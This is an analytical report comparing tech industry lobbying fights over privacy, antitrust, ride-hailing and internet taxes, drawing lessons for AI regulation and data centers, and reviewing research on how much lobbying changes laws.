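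The internet companies had an unusual advantage because they ran the websites where people learned about the bills. That advantage isn't always enough. TikTok could also reach its users directly in 2024, but its appeal to them backfired.

### State privacy laws after 2018

California passed a broad privacy law in 2018 under the threat of a ballot measure. Congress never passed a national one, so technology companies offered the other states a milder model.

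Virginia adopted that model in 2021. Its law lets people opt out of some uses of their personal data, but only the attorney general can enforce it, so they can't sue a company that violates it. State Senator Dave Marsden, the chief sponsor, said that an Amazon lobbyist wrote the first draft (Feathers and Ng, *Tech industry groups are watering down attempts at privacy regulation, one state*, 2022). Reuters, which obtained confidential Amazon documents, also reported that the company drafted the bill (Dastin, Kirkham and Kalra, *The Amazon lobbyists who kill US consumer privacy protections*). Amazon had increased its annual political donations in Virginia from $27,750 in 2016 to $277,500 in 2020, according to *Laboratories of Capture*, a report for the political reform group Issue One (Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland).

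Marsden and his colleagues relied on the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, for neutral answers to their questions. Zeng and colleagues report that Amazon had referred Marsden to the forum and told him that Amazon helped fund it. The forum told The Markup, which first published Feathers and Ng's article, that large technology companies provide a small percentage of its funding and that donors don't set its agenda.

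Virginia provides the best evidence in any of these fights that a company shaped a law's wording, because the sponsor said who wrote the draft, which came before the bill. It is harder to know what Virginia would have done without Amazon. The state may have passed no privacy law, since Marsden said that "there wasn't anybody else trying to write anything".

Trade associations then promoted the text of Virginia's privacy law in other states. The Internet Association urged Minnesota legislators to "mirror" it. The State Privacy and Security Coalition, which represents technology companies and other large businesses, asked Hawaii's legislators to kill a bill that differed too much from it. In an early count, The Markup found that 14 of 20 state privacy bills used Virginia's framework or a weaker one.

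Utah's law also began with wording from the industry. In late 2019, a lawyer for technology companies called State Senator Kirk Cullimore and sent him suggested language, which Cullimore introduced as a bill. A lobbyist for the State Privacy and Security Coalition later helped him present a revised version, which became law in 2022.

Feathers and Ng counted 445 lobbyists and lobbying firms working for five large technology companies and two trade groups in 31 states that considered privacy bills. That is about 14 per state, though some probably also worked on other bills. Some of the reported spending increases are large only as percentages. Zeng and colleagues report that Apple's lobbying spending in Washington State rose by 4,453 percent in 2019, to only $52,500.

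### What happened to stronger privacy bills

Connecticut shows the industry's influence over a bill's content more clearly than Virginia does, because a stronger bill came first. In 2020, Senate Majority Leader Bob Duff proposed a law that would have let people sue. A revised version died in committee in 2021 after technology groups, hospitals, automakers and retailers opposed it. The sponsor of the bill that passed in 2022 acknowledged working out its language in conversation with Andrew Kingman of the State Privacy and Security Coalition. Consumer Reports supported that bill only to prevent something weaker.

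In Maine, the stronger of two competing privacy bills drew 256 lobbying reports, more than any other bill that session, according to a summary of Issue One's research by Captain Compliance, a privacy software company. Both bills died in April 2024. The industry lost the bill it preferred, which was modeled on Virginia's and Connecticut's laws, but companies could keep collecting data under the existing rules.

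Montana's legislature passed a relatively strong privacy law after Senator Daniel Zolnikov noticed that lobbyists were pushing Utah's weak text in his state while accepting Connecticut's stronger one in Maryland. Maryland's 2024 law went further than Connecticut's by limiting companies to collecting data that is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the service a customer requests and by banning the sale of sensitive data.

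Color of Change's *The Tech Industry Playbook To Pass Weak, Ineffectual State 'Privacy' Laws* (2025) counts 17 states with "industry-drafted" laws and blames the industry for the patchwork of state laws that the industry complains about. Kirkham and Dastin report that Amazon told Reuters it would prefer a single federal law to a patchwork. The label "industry-drafted" is too broad, since it covers Connecticut's law, which began as a legislator's proposal that the industry rewrote. The industry is partly to blame for the patchwork because lobbyists promoted different texts in different states, but they didn't cause all the differences. California's law grew out of a proposed ballot measure, and Maryland's legislature passed its stricter limits despite industry opposition.

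### The antitrust bill that never reached a vote

The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have stopped the largest online platforms from favoring their own products over competitors'. It would have kept Amazon, for example, from giving its own brands an unfair advantage in search results. Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Chuck Grassley, a Republican, sponsored it, and the Judiciary Committees of both chambers approved it with votes from both parties. Smaller companies that depend on the platforms, such as Yelp, supported it.

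Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta and their trade groups spent almost $95 million on lobbying from 2021 to September 2022 (Edgerton and Birnbaum, 2022). The advocacy group Public Citizen found that the bill's opponents had spent nearly $277 million on lobbying and its supporters about $45 million (Common Dreams, 2022). Those totals cover lobbying on all issues, so the six-to-one ratio compares the two sides' overall lobbying spending, not what they spent on this bill.

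The bill would expire when the two-year Congress ended in January 2023, so opponents would win if Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer didn't schedule a vote before then. Schumer had promised one, but in July 2022 he told donors that the bill lacked the votes to pass. Klobuchar then said there would be no vote before the August recess because Democrats had given priority to the Inflation Reduction Act, a large tax and spending bill (The Washington Times, 2022). In September the Senate had to fund the government, and it planned to meet for only two weeks in October before the midterm elections.

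Edgerton and Birnbaum report that technology lobbyists were trying to delay the bill until that Congress ended, because Republicans were likely to win the House and their leader there, Kevin McCarthy, opposed it. Republicans did win the House. By mid-December Schumer still hadn't called a vote, and the bill expired.

The two sides never agreed on whether the bill had the 60 votes it needed. Klobuchar was confident it would pass if it reached the floor. The Computer & Communications Industry Association gave the lack of 60 votes as its first reason the bill wasn't getting floor time (CCIA, 2022). Its president, Matt Schruers, told Bloomberg that if supporters had the votes, "it wouldn't be a bill, it would be a law". That follows only if Schumer would have scheduled any bill that could pass.

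Lobbying may have created doubts among senators, some of whom worried about the bill's effect on content moderation, or it may have made Schumer reluctant to force a vote that would divide Democrats. The crowded calendar is also a good explanation for the lack of a vote. Without a recorded vote, senators who opposed the bill did not have to reveal their position or defend siding with the companies.

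### Ride-hailing companies and Proposition 22

Uber usually began operating in a city without following local rules, quickly built a large customer base, and sent lobbyists to the state capital, according to OnLabor's *Uber's Political Program in the States*. By January 2018, 41 states had taken away some or all local power to regulate ride-hailing companies, according to *Uber State Interference* (2018), a report by the National Employment Law Project, a labor advocacy group. The Regulatory Review's *Uber and Lyft Lobby Their Way to Deregulation and Preemption* (2018) reports that the two companies together had more lobbyists than Amazon, Microsoft and Walmart combined.

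The figure of 41 covers a wide range of laws. Texas, Florida and Ohio barred all local control, while other states left cities some authority. Some statewide rules were also sensible. Mobility Lab, a transportation research group, cites a California law that let drivers work with one business license instead of possibly needing one for every city they drove in.

In 2016, Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million on a ballot measure to loosen Austin's rules on drivers' background checks. Voters rejected it, and both companies stopped operating in the city. The Texas legislature overrode the city's rules the next year, and the companies returned.

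In 2019 California's legislature passed a law that made it harder for companies to treat workers as independent contractors, who have no right to the minimum wage, overtime or unemployment insurance. Uber, Lyft and several delivery companies responded with Proposition 22, a 2020 ballot measure that kept their drivers as contractors. In return it guaranteed drivers minimum earnings, health care subsidies and vehicle insurance. It also restricted some local regulation of drivers, according to Ballotpedia's *Ridesharing preemption conflicts between state and local governments*.

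The companies spent about $200 million on Proposition 22, roughly ten times as much as the unions and other opponents, and more than crypto groups spent on the 2026 congressional elections. The measure passed with almost 59 percent of the vote, and the California Supreme Court upheld it in 2024. The money surely helped, but Austin's voters had rejected a measure whose supporters had a similar spending advantage. Many Californians used these services and had heard the companies warn of higher fares and longer waits if the measure failed.

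### A federal limit on the states that passed

Supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws often cite the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, drew on it when he proposed an AI moratorium in 2024, according to the institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*. The technology trade association CCIA calls the 1998 approach "a proven strategy" that helped the internet grow.

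The act barred states and localities from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years. It also barred taxes that singled out online commerce or taxed the same online sale more than once. States could still collect ordinary sales taxes on goods sold online where existing law allowed it.

The first proposals went further. At a 1997 hearing, a Texas tax official objected that the moratorium had no end date, and Tim Kaine, then a Richmond city councilman, called an indefinite ban unnecessary because so few places taxed the internet. The Senate Commerce Committee voted 14 to 5 for a version that would have lasted until January 2004, according to its *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (1998).

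Local officials, business representatives and academics then negotiated a compromise. American City & County's *Internet bill compromise reached* reports that the deal limited the ban to six taxes, set it to expire in January 2001 and created a commission to study how to tax online sales. The National Governors Association and the main organizations of cities and counties endorsed it. In October, some senators wanted a four-year ban, governors asked for no more than three years, and Congress settled on three.

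The act passed because its supporters won the states' consent by asking for less. The final text let states keep the access taxes they already collected, which had raised only about $50 million in 1997. President Clinton had endorsed the bill, and the Treasury supported its goals. Congress passed it as part of a roughly 4,000-page spending bill, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Bill Prevents Internet Taxes* (1999). Supporters of AI preemption also tried to use must-pass bills, but governors and attorneys general were still fighting the effort.

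Goodman (2025), a law professor, argues in *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Over-Broad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional* that the tax ban is a poor precedent for the 2025 AI moratorium. The tax ban covered one well-defined kind of law for three years, while the House's moratorium covered almost all AI regulation for ten. Congress can regulate interstate commerce, and online sales fit that category more clearly than a Tennessee company's sale of AI products to Tennessee schools. Goodman adds that even the tax ban might not survive *Murphy v. NCAA*, a 2018 Supreme Court decision that limits Congress's power to tell states what laws they may pass.

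State officials have another reason to distrust the precedent. In the 1998 debate, Senator Byron Dorgan predicted that the moratorium's supporters would return to ask for an extension and eventually a permanent ban (Congressional Record, *Internet Tax Freedom Act*, 1998). Congress extended the moratorium eight times and made it permanent in 2016 (Congressional Research Service, *The Internet Tax Freedom Act*, 2016). By one estimate, states and localities were by then giving up as much as $6.5 billion a year in revenue, assuming they would all have taxed internet access.

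The states' early consent didn't protect them later. The House passed a five-year extension of the Internet tax ban over the opposition of 39 governors, Walmart and Sears, according to InternetNews' *U.S. House Votes to Extend Internet Tax Ban*. The opponents won a shorter extension, but the ban continued. A state legislator could therefore reasonably doubt that the three-year override in the June 2026 AI draft would have ended after three years.

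### The five fights compared

| | SOPA and PIPA | State privacy laws | 2022 antitrust bill | Ride-hailing | Internet tax ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proposal | Block foreign pirate sites | Give people rights over their data | Stop platforms favoring their own products | Override city rules; keep drivers as contractors | Bar new taxes on internet access |
| Technology companies | Nearly united against the bills | Mostly united behind weaker laws | Four largest opposed; Yelp and others in favor | United | Mostly in favor |
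| Their opponents | Film and music industries | Consumer groups, some legislators | Smaller rivals, antitrust advocates | Cities, taxi companies, unions | Cities and states, until the compromise |
| Public attention | Very high | Low | Fairly low | High in some cities and in California | Low |
| Where decided | Congress, before a floor vote | State legislatures | Senate, without a floor vote | State legislatures; California voters | Congress, in a spending bill |
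| Spending | About $93 million on each side in 2011, all issues | No national total | $277 million against $45 million, all issues | About $200 million for Proposition 22 | No reliable total |
| Result | Bills shelved | Virginia's model spread; a few stronger laws | Bill expired | 41 states limited local rules; Proposition 22 passed | Passed, later permanent |

Technology companies got most of what they wanted in all five fights, including two that the public followed closely, so public attention doesn't always hurt them. In the SOPA and Proposition 22 campaigns, the companies could tell millions of people that a service they used every day would get worse if the companies lost.

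### What carries over to AI and data centers

That advantage mostly disappears in a fight over a data center. Austin's residents lost Uber and Lyft after voting against the companies' measure, but someone in Piqua who votes to ban data centers can keep using the same AI products. The neighbors live with the noise and other noticeable drawbacks. Developers offered tax revenue and jobs but didn't win over most of the towns that voted on data centers in November 2026.

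State preemption, in which state law overrides local rules, is harder for data center developers to use than it was for ride-hailing companies. A legislator who overrode a city's ride-hailing rules angered city officials and taxi companies but pleased many passengers. Overriding a town's ban on data centers would anger the residents who voted for it and please few other people there. Developers also have less need to overturn a local defeat because they can often build in another town, whereas Uber couldn't serve Austin's passengers from somewhere else.

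The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls privacy law the nearest precedent for the debate over a moratorium on state AI laws, because states acted while Congress argued over preemption. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who later drafted the federal AI bills, concluded from the privacy fight that Congress should act before states have AI laws to protect. He blamed state legislators for blocking a federal privacy law and said in IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* that they feel "a creative ownership over their frameworks".

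State AI safety laws have also spread by copying, most visibly from California to New York. Safety groups sponsored California's bill and the industry fought to narrow it, whereas Amazon's lobbyist wrote the first draft of Virginia's privacy law and consumer groups had no competing draft. Illinois then added independent audits to the AI template, much as Maryland added stricter limits to the privacy template.

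Federal legislation on AI developers could expire without a vote, as Klobuchar's antitrust bill did. By September 2026, the FRONTIER Act had made less progress than her bill had when it stalled. But delay helps AI companies less reliably than it helped the platforms in 2022. The platforms wanted Congress to leave the law alone, whereas many AI companies want it to override state laws, which states can keep passing while Congress does nothing.

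The split among AI companies also takes a new form. Technology companies have taken opposite sides before, but Yelp and Google were in different businesses, and Yelp wanted protection from Google. Anthropic and OpenAI sell similar products, and Anthropic has supported rules that apply to itself. Legislators can therefore cite a large developer when others call a safety law unworkable, and some of them get help at election time. Virginia's legislators had neither kind of support when they considered Amazon's privacy bill.

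The split between companies has limits. Anthropic praised California's SB 53 for requiring disclosure instead of prescribing technical measures, so its support for the bill doesn't show that it would accept much stricter rules. The split also matters much less in disputes over data centers, because companies on both sides need the computing power. Anthropic has lobbied on energy infrastructure and permitting too, and residents who oppose a data center can't expect the company to fund their campaign.

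## What research finds about lobbying's effect on laws

Famous fights such as SOPA and Proposition 22 can't show how often lobbying works, so researchers have also studied hundreds of policies at a time and run experiments on legislators. Most of this research finds that lobbying does little to change legislators' positions once a bill is moving. There is stronger evidence that it helps stop bills early. Few studies can show whether lobbying changed a law's wording or delayed it, although much of the fighting over AI has been about wording and dates.

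### Why comparing spending with outcomes misleads

*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) shows why lobbying's effect can't be measured by checking whether the side that lobbies more gets its way more often. Kang identified 538 energy policies that members of Congress proposed in 2007 and 2008, and determined whether the coal, oil and gas, nuclear and renewable energy industries lobbied for or against each one.

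| Who lobbied | Share of the policies | Share that became law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 14.5% | 0% |
| Supporters only | 41.8% | 8.4% |
| Opponents only | 12.6% | 4.4% |
| Both sides | 31.0% | 13.8% |

A better explanation for these differences is that both sides spend money on proposals that look likely to advance and ignore those that don't. If lobbying caused the differences, opponents would raise a proposal's chances from 8.4 to 13.8 percent by lobbying against it.

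This kind of selection can bias a comparison in either direction. Lobbying will look more effective than it is if trade associations mostly join campaigns that are already winning, and less effective if they spend most when a law they like is in danger. Opponents' responses cause a similar problem. Suppose one company's lobbying raises a bill's chances by five percentage points and a rival's lowers them by five. Comparing the bill's fate with total spending would show no effect, even though either company would have been worse off if it hadn't lobbied.

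The prospect of lobbying can also influence a rule when no lobbying occurs. In a model by Groll and O'Halloran, an agency proposes a rule and the regulated industry then decides how hard to lobby to weaken it. Lobbying burdens the agency and costs the industry money. Suppose the agency prefers a regulation level of 10 and the industry prefers 0. If the burden on the agency is moderate compared with the industry's cost, the rule might end up at 6 after some lobbying. If the burden is heavy enough, the agency proposes 0 from the start. The industry then gets everything it wants without spending anything, so a study of lobbying reports would find no influence.

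Researchers have three main ways to address these problems. They can persuade lobbyists to choose their targets at random, as the advocacy group did in the experiment on donors' access to Congress. They can look for something that changes how much a group lobbies but has no other connection to the outcome. Or they can build a mathematical model of how groups decide to lobby and fit it to the data. Each method relies on its own assumptions, which may also be wrong.

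### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues randomly selected 98 federal issues on which interest groups were active, to avoid studying only famous bills. They interviewed the main advocates and followed each issue from 1999 to 2002. They found that lobbying generally had a very small effect on policy, according to Kang's summary. Groups with more resources than their opponents did modestly better when defending existing policy.

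The study attributes this partly to the number of stages at which opponents can stop a proposal. Supporters also have to draw attention to a change, while opponents can simply point to the uncertain consequences of any new policy.

The 98 issues came from interviews with lobbyists, so they exclude any issue that nobody was lobbying on. The sample is also too small to distinguish a modest effect from none.

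### A model of energy lobbying

Kang's main innovation was to follow policies instead of bills. A proposal to extend a tax credit for solar energy, for example, failed as part of an energy bill but became law inside the 2008 bank bailout. A study of bills would have counted that as a loss for the solar industry. Only five of the 445 bills that contained Kang's 538 policies passed (1.1 percent), but 45 of the policies became law (8.4 percent).

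In Kang's model, each of the four industries decides whether to lobby on a policy and how much to spend, taking the others' likely choices into account. Kang fitted the model to the real pattern of lobbying and enactment. On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by 0.05 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.42. When both sides lobbied, about a fifth of their effects canceled out.

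Kang estimates that lobbying still earned average returns of 137 to 152 percent, so each dollar spent brought back that dollar plus about $1.40 to $1.50. Such a tiny effect could be profitable because the stakes were so large. The average policy was worth an estimated $802 million to the coal industry, which spent about $292,000 on each one it lobbied on. At those amounts, changing a policy's chances by 0.09 percentage points would be enough to earn a return of 146 percent.

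The estimated returns depend heavily on the model. Nobody can observe what most policies are worth to an industry, so Kang inferred it from lobbying spending, assuming that each industry kept spending until another dollar would no longer pay for itself. Because the first dollars achieve more than later ones in the model, an industry that spends this way earns more than it spends, so a positive return is partly built into the method. One of the estimates is reassuringly close to authorized budgets. Kang estimated that policies directly affecting the renewable energy industry were worth $770 million to it on average, and 27 policies with a stated budget, most of them for renewables, authorized an average of $736 million.

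Kang also found that opposing a policy works much better than supporting one, but this difference depends on the formula Kang chose for turning money into influence, and it disappears under an alternative formula. Under the chosen formula, if a single industry spent $3 million against a policy that was otherwise certain to pass, the policy's chance of passing would fall by 1.2 percentage points. The same sum spent in favor of a policy that was otherwise certain to fail would raise its chance by 0.05 points. The confidence interval for the first figure runs from a fall of 2.5 points to a rise of 0.1, so it includes zero.

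The study covers only policies that a member of Congress has already put into a bill. Kang points out that lobbying may affect which policies get into bills, and that the mere presence of well-equipped interest groups may keep some policies off the agenda. The results therefore don't show that Congress would pass roughly the same laws if lobbying disappeared.

### Bills in Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin

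Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin require organizations to report which bills they lobby on and which side they take. Butler and Miller (2022) used these records in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* to compare two ways lobbying might work. It could win over the legislators who vote on a bill in committee, or influence which bills the legislature takes up.

The research found no sign that lobbying changed votes on the committees responsible for each bill. Lobbying did strongly predict which bills reached the agenda, and lobbying against a bill predicted its fate better than lobbying for it. This fits with chairs' power over their committees' schedules.

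Butler and Miller found that opposition from lobbyists predicted a lower chance that a bill would advance. This doesn't prove that the opposition stopped those bills, but the result probably isn't explained by lobbyists choosing bills according to their chance of passing. Lobbyists have little reason to fight a bill that is already sure to fail, and if they concentrate on bills with a good chance, the bills they oppose should advance more often than others. Groups may still oppose bills that legislators dislike anyway, for example because they are expensive or badly drafted. A chair might then have dropped the same bills without hearing from any lobbyist.

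This finding looks more favorable to lobbying than Kang's, even though 72 percent of the policies Kang studied also died before reaching the floor. But Kang estimated the effect of spending, while Butler and Miller recorded organizations' positions. An organization's position could matter a great deal even if its extra spending matters very little. For example, a chair who learns that the state's hospitals oppose a bill may drop it whether they spent $5,000 or $500,000 delivering the message.

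### Four experiments with real lobbyists

For four experiments reported in *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023), Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer persuaded three lobbyists to let the legislators who received their research be chosen at random. In the first, in a southern state in 2016, a disabled veteran who regularly lobbied the legislature met lawmakers in their offices and briefed them on bills to help veterans. In the other three, in a northern state between 2016 and 2018, a private college's lobbyist and the president of a trade association for colleges sent legislators information about education programs and asked them to tweet their support.

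The table shows the percentage of legislators who publicly supported the lobbyist's position, by cosponsoring a bill in the first experiment and by tweeting in the others.

| Experiment | Without the lobbyist's information | With it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Veterans' bills, 2016 | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| Education programs, 2016 | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Education programs, 2017 | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Student aid, 2018 | 0% | 0% |

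None of the differences is statistically significant. Sending the information in two years did not help either, since legislators who received it from the college in both 2016 and 2017 tweeted support less often than those who never received it.

After adjusting for differences between the veterans' bills, Camp and colleagues estimated that the advocate lowered cosponsorship by 1.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points either way. The advocate could therefore have raised cosponsorship by almost three points without the study detecting it.

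In the same experiment, a member of the legislature's staff gave some lawmakers the same briefings, and 26.7 percent of those lawmakers supported the bills. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust a nonpartisan staffer more than a lobbyist. But by chance, the staffer got a disproportionate share of the briefings on two popular bills. Adjusted for that, the estimated effect was four points with a margin of error of about six, so it too could have been zero. The conclusion therefore relies largely on an experiment from the year before, in which the same staffer's briefings raised cosponsorship by about five points.

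The experiments also tested only one kind of lobbying, which was giving legislators information about bills that were already mostly written. In the 2016 and 2017 education experiments, legislators who didn't get the research also received an email asking for their support, so the comparison measures the effect of the research but not of the request.

The education experiments excluded some of the most powerful legislators. In 2016, the researchers left out a handful of party leaders because the college's lobbyist needed to contact all of them, which suggests that he considered them too important to assign at random. In 2018, the researchers left out the leaders of each chamber and of key committees. If lobbying works mostly through leaders, these experiments would miss most of its effect.

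Other experiments have had mixed results. Camp and colleagues describe one in which lobbying legislators' staff raised public support for a budget item by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took the staffer to dinner. In another, phone calls from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, though there was some evidence that calls from constituents did.

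### The return on a 2004 tax break

The best-known estimate of the return on lobbying is 22,000 percent. It comes from *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009), which studied a tax provision in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004. The provision let companies bring foreign profits home during a one-year window at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of the usual 35 percent. The paper found that companies lobbying for it saved more than $220 in tax for every dollar they spent on lobbying.

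According to a newspaper report quoted in Tax Research UK's *22,000%* (2009), 93 companies spent $283 million on lobbying and saved $62 billion, about 220 times as much. The drugmaker Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million and saved more than $2 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby?* (2009).

Congress had other reasons to pass the law, so dividing savings by lobbying spending gives lobbying too much credit. The World Trade Organization had ruled a US export subsidy illegal, and the European Union had imposed tariffs in response. Repealing the subsidy would save the Treasury about $50 billion, and an election was approaching, so legislators were looking for a popular way to use the money. Companies that lobbied in 2004 were probably competing more over what kind of tax cut Congress would pass than over whether it would pass one.

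Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014), in *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*, tried to isolate the effect of additional lobbying. They measured how much each company had increased its political spending since the previous Congress. To find differences in lobbying that were unrelated to how much money a company kept abroad, they used the ideology of the member of Congress who had historically received the most money from the company's political action committee. They reasoned that a company with a conservative ally wouldn't need to lobby as hard for a tax cut. By this method, an extra $1 million of lobbying was associated with $32.35 million in tax savings for the median company.

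That is about a seventh of the earlier figure. It may still be too high, because companies choose their allies, and industries that prefer conservative allies may also keep more money abroad. A more serious problem is that the low rate was available to every company with foreign profits, whether or not it had lobbied. A company that spent an extra $1 million on lobbying could make the provision more likely to pass, but couldn't get a lower rate than its competitors. Large savings and large lobbying budgets may go together mainly because the companies with the most money abroad had the most reason to lobby.

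Both estimates also describe a campaign that succeeded. An average return for all such campaigns would have to include companies that spent years lobbying for a tax break they never got. Kang's estimated returns are much lower, partly because they account for the chance that lobbying fails and the chance that a policy would have passed without it. Stephen Mazza told The Christian Science Monitor that nobody knows whether the 2004 return was typical, because the benefit of lobbying is usually impossible to measure.

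### A one-point change in the odds

A company might sensibly pay for lobbying even if no study could detect its effect, as a data center tax exemption shows. Virginia's exemption will cost the state about $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027, most of which the companies would otherwise owe in tax. Suppose legislators propose to end it, and it has an 80 percent chance of surviving without lobbying. The companies spend $3 million to defend it, more than four times what the Data Center Coalition's Virginia arm spent on television ads in 2026, and this raises its chances to 81 percent.

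One percent of $1.3 billion is $13 million, so the companies gain a net $10 million from one year of the exemption. They would break even if the campaign improved the odds by just under a quarter of a percentage point. The exemption may be worth less to them than it costs the state, because they could avoid some of the tax by building elsewhere. At half the value, they would still gain $6.5 million for their $3 million.

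Companies also have a financial reason to lobby together. A company with a tenth of the benefit would gain $1.3 million from the higher odds, which is too little to justify paying for the whole campaign but enough to justify paying a tenth of the cost. It would gain even more if its competitors paid instead. Trade associations exist partly to spread such costs among the companies that benefit.

Even if researchers could persuade the industry to lobby in only a random half of 100 similar fights over tax exemptions, chance would typically put their estimate of the effect off by about eight points. They couldn't distinguish a one-point effect from no effect or a negative one. They would need about 50,000 fights to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, but lawmakers considered repeal in at least nine states in 2026.

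Lobbying can therefore be very profitable even when a study finds no significant effect on a bill's chances. This doesn't show that it works, because the one-point effect is an assumption. The nearest estimate, Kang's 1.2 points for $3 million, comes from federal energy policy almost two decades ago, and its margin of error includes zero. A company deciding whether to pay for lobbying faces the same uncertainty, and it can't run 50,000 trials either. It may lobby because a small chance of influence is worth the price, or because its managers don't want to explain to shareholders why it didn't.

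Diminishing returns are one explanation for why companies don't spend far more on lobbying, even if its returns are this high. The tenth meeting with a committee chair may add almost nothing to what the first accomplished, so a campaign can be well worth its cost overall even though doubling it would waste money.

### Whose preferences become law

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page went much further in 2014, reporting that economic elites and business groups strongly influenced federal policy while average citizens had little or no independent influence. They studied 1,779 proposed policies from 1981 to 2002. For each, they estimated how much people at different income levels supported it, noted which side interest groups took, and checked whether it took effect within four years.

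"Testing Theories of American Politics" (Gilens and Page, 2014) measured interest groups' positions but not how much the groups lobbied. The study became famous as evidence that lobbyists run the country, but it can't separate the effect of lobbying on policy from the effects of campaign money, shared beliefs or fear of lost investment.

Later debate has mostly been about the public. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, questioned whether Gilens and Page could infer cause when wealthy and average citizens wanted such similar things. In the data, support among people with middle incomes and those near the top of the income range had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. If Congress passes something that both groups want, the result doesn't show which group influenced it.

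Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, responded to a critique by the political scientist Peter Enns. He argued that ordinary citizens often get what they want only because richer people want it too. The distinction is fair, since a group that wins by coincidence will lose as soon as its interests diverge from those of the rich. Enns (2015), in *Reconsidering the Middle*, replied that a comparison Gilens had used to show an advantage for the affluent covered only 5.1 percent of the proposals. If the middle-income group had got its way on those proposals as often as the affluent did, about 20 outcomes would have changed, or 1.1 percent of the total. But a count of wins and losses can't show whether the middle-income group caused its own wins.

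Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, identified a flaw in how Gilens separated the groups. Gilens looked only at policies on which the groups' support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns shows that this can hide the influence of the poor, through an effect known as Simpson's paradox.

Suppose the affluent favor two of four hypothetical policies more than the poor do. Those two have the support of 20 and 40 percent of the poor, and their chances of passing are 40 and 50 percent, respectively. The poor favor the other two more than the affluent do. Those have the support of 60 and 80 percent of the poor, and their chances of passing are 35 and 45 percent. Within each pair, the policy with more support among the poor is more likely to pass. Across all four, that relationship disappears, because the policies that the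 affluent favor more have a higher baseline chance of passing. A researcher who looked only at all four together would wrongly conclude that the opinions of the poor made no difference.

Enns also found that policy reflected the general public's preferences even after accounting for the positions of business and other interest groups. This undermines the claim that the public has no influence, but it doesn't rule out business influence.

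In a 2026 blog post about this research, the statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns how much it changes, since policies still become law more often when the affluent support them more than others do. Enns doubts that this amounts to an advantage, because the same pattern also makes some policies that most affluent people oppose more likely to pass. They agreed that the data don't cover the very rich, such as people who finance super PACs. The "affluent" in the study are at the 90th percentile of income, which in 2022 meant a family earning about $155,000, such as two teachers in California.

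### Studies of AI bills

Researchers have begun to study AI legislation with similar methods, but several of the main studies don't measure lobbying. *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, by Khan, Akengin and colleagues, analyzed 1,419 state AI bills from 2017 to 2026 and treated a bill's progress as two hurdles, first reaching a floor vote and then becoming law. Referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to a floor vote, while agreement between the parties mattered most for enactment. States passed AI laws at eight times the federal rate.

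Separating the hurdles is useful because different people control them. The importance of committees fits Butler and Miller's finding that lobbying works through the agenda. But legislatures may also send their most complicated or ambitious bills to specialist committees, and those bills would have trouble passing in any committee. Committee referral doesn't measure lobbying, so the result can't show whether lobbyists made the first hurdle harder to clear.

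In the Brookings Institution analysis *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) studied 386 bills from 2025 using a method that searches for combinations of conditions that go with a particular result. The six conditions, none of which measures lobbying, were income, success in reducing poverty, workforce skills, the business environment, the governor's party and how the state usually votes.

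Denford and colleagues mention lobbying only to explain their results. Many bills hadn't passed in rich, Democratic-leaning states, and they speculate that powerful technology companies there persuade legislators to stall. They also found fewer failed bills in states with strong business environments, and suggest that companies help legislators improve bills. Both explanations are plausible, but without data on lobbying they can't be tested, and industry influence could be used to explain either a bill's failure or its survival. All six conditions describe states rather than bills, so they can't explain why a legislature passes one AI bill and drops another.

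If companies lobby hard on 30 AI bills and ignore 900, an average across all of them will hide even a large effect of lobbying. More than 1,000 AI bills were in circulation in 2025, but only a few dozen were substantive regulation, according to Dean Ball, a former White House official quoted by the Consumer Federation of America (2025). Others created task forces or funded programs. Passage rates also varied by topic in the Brookings data, where 38.6 percent of bills on responsible governance had passed, compared with 15.5 percent of those on transparency and trust.

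So few AI bills advance in Congress that there is little variation in outcomes to explain. *From Proposals to Enactment*, an earlier statistical study, found that 4.23 percent of federal AI bills reached any final outcome.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to studying attempts at influence. It examines whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence that nobody else can match, using 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information.

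In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, civil society groups 2.3 times as many and trade associations 1.7 times. Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, which suggests companies leave the formal arguments to the associations that represent them.

However, the number of sources in a comment is a poor guide to its influence. A company can describe its own unpublished test results without citing anything, and an official may find that more useful than 20 academic papers. The study doesn't count meetings or lobbying spending, and it can't compare the comments with outcomes because many of the proposals haven't led to a regulation. Tran and colleagues cite research on other federal rules, which found that in about two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment,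 the rule's binding wording stayed the same.

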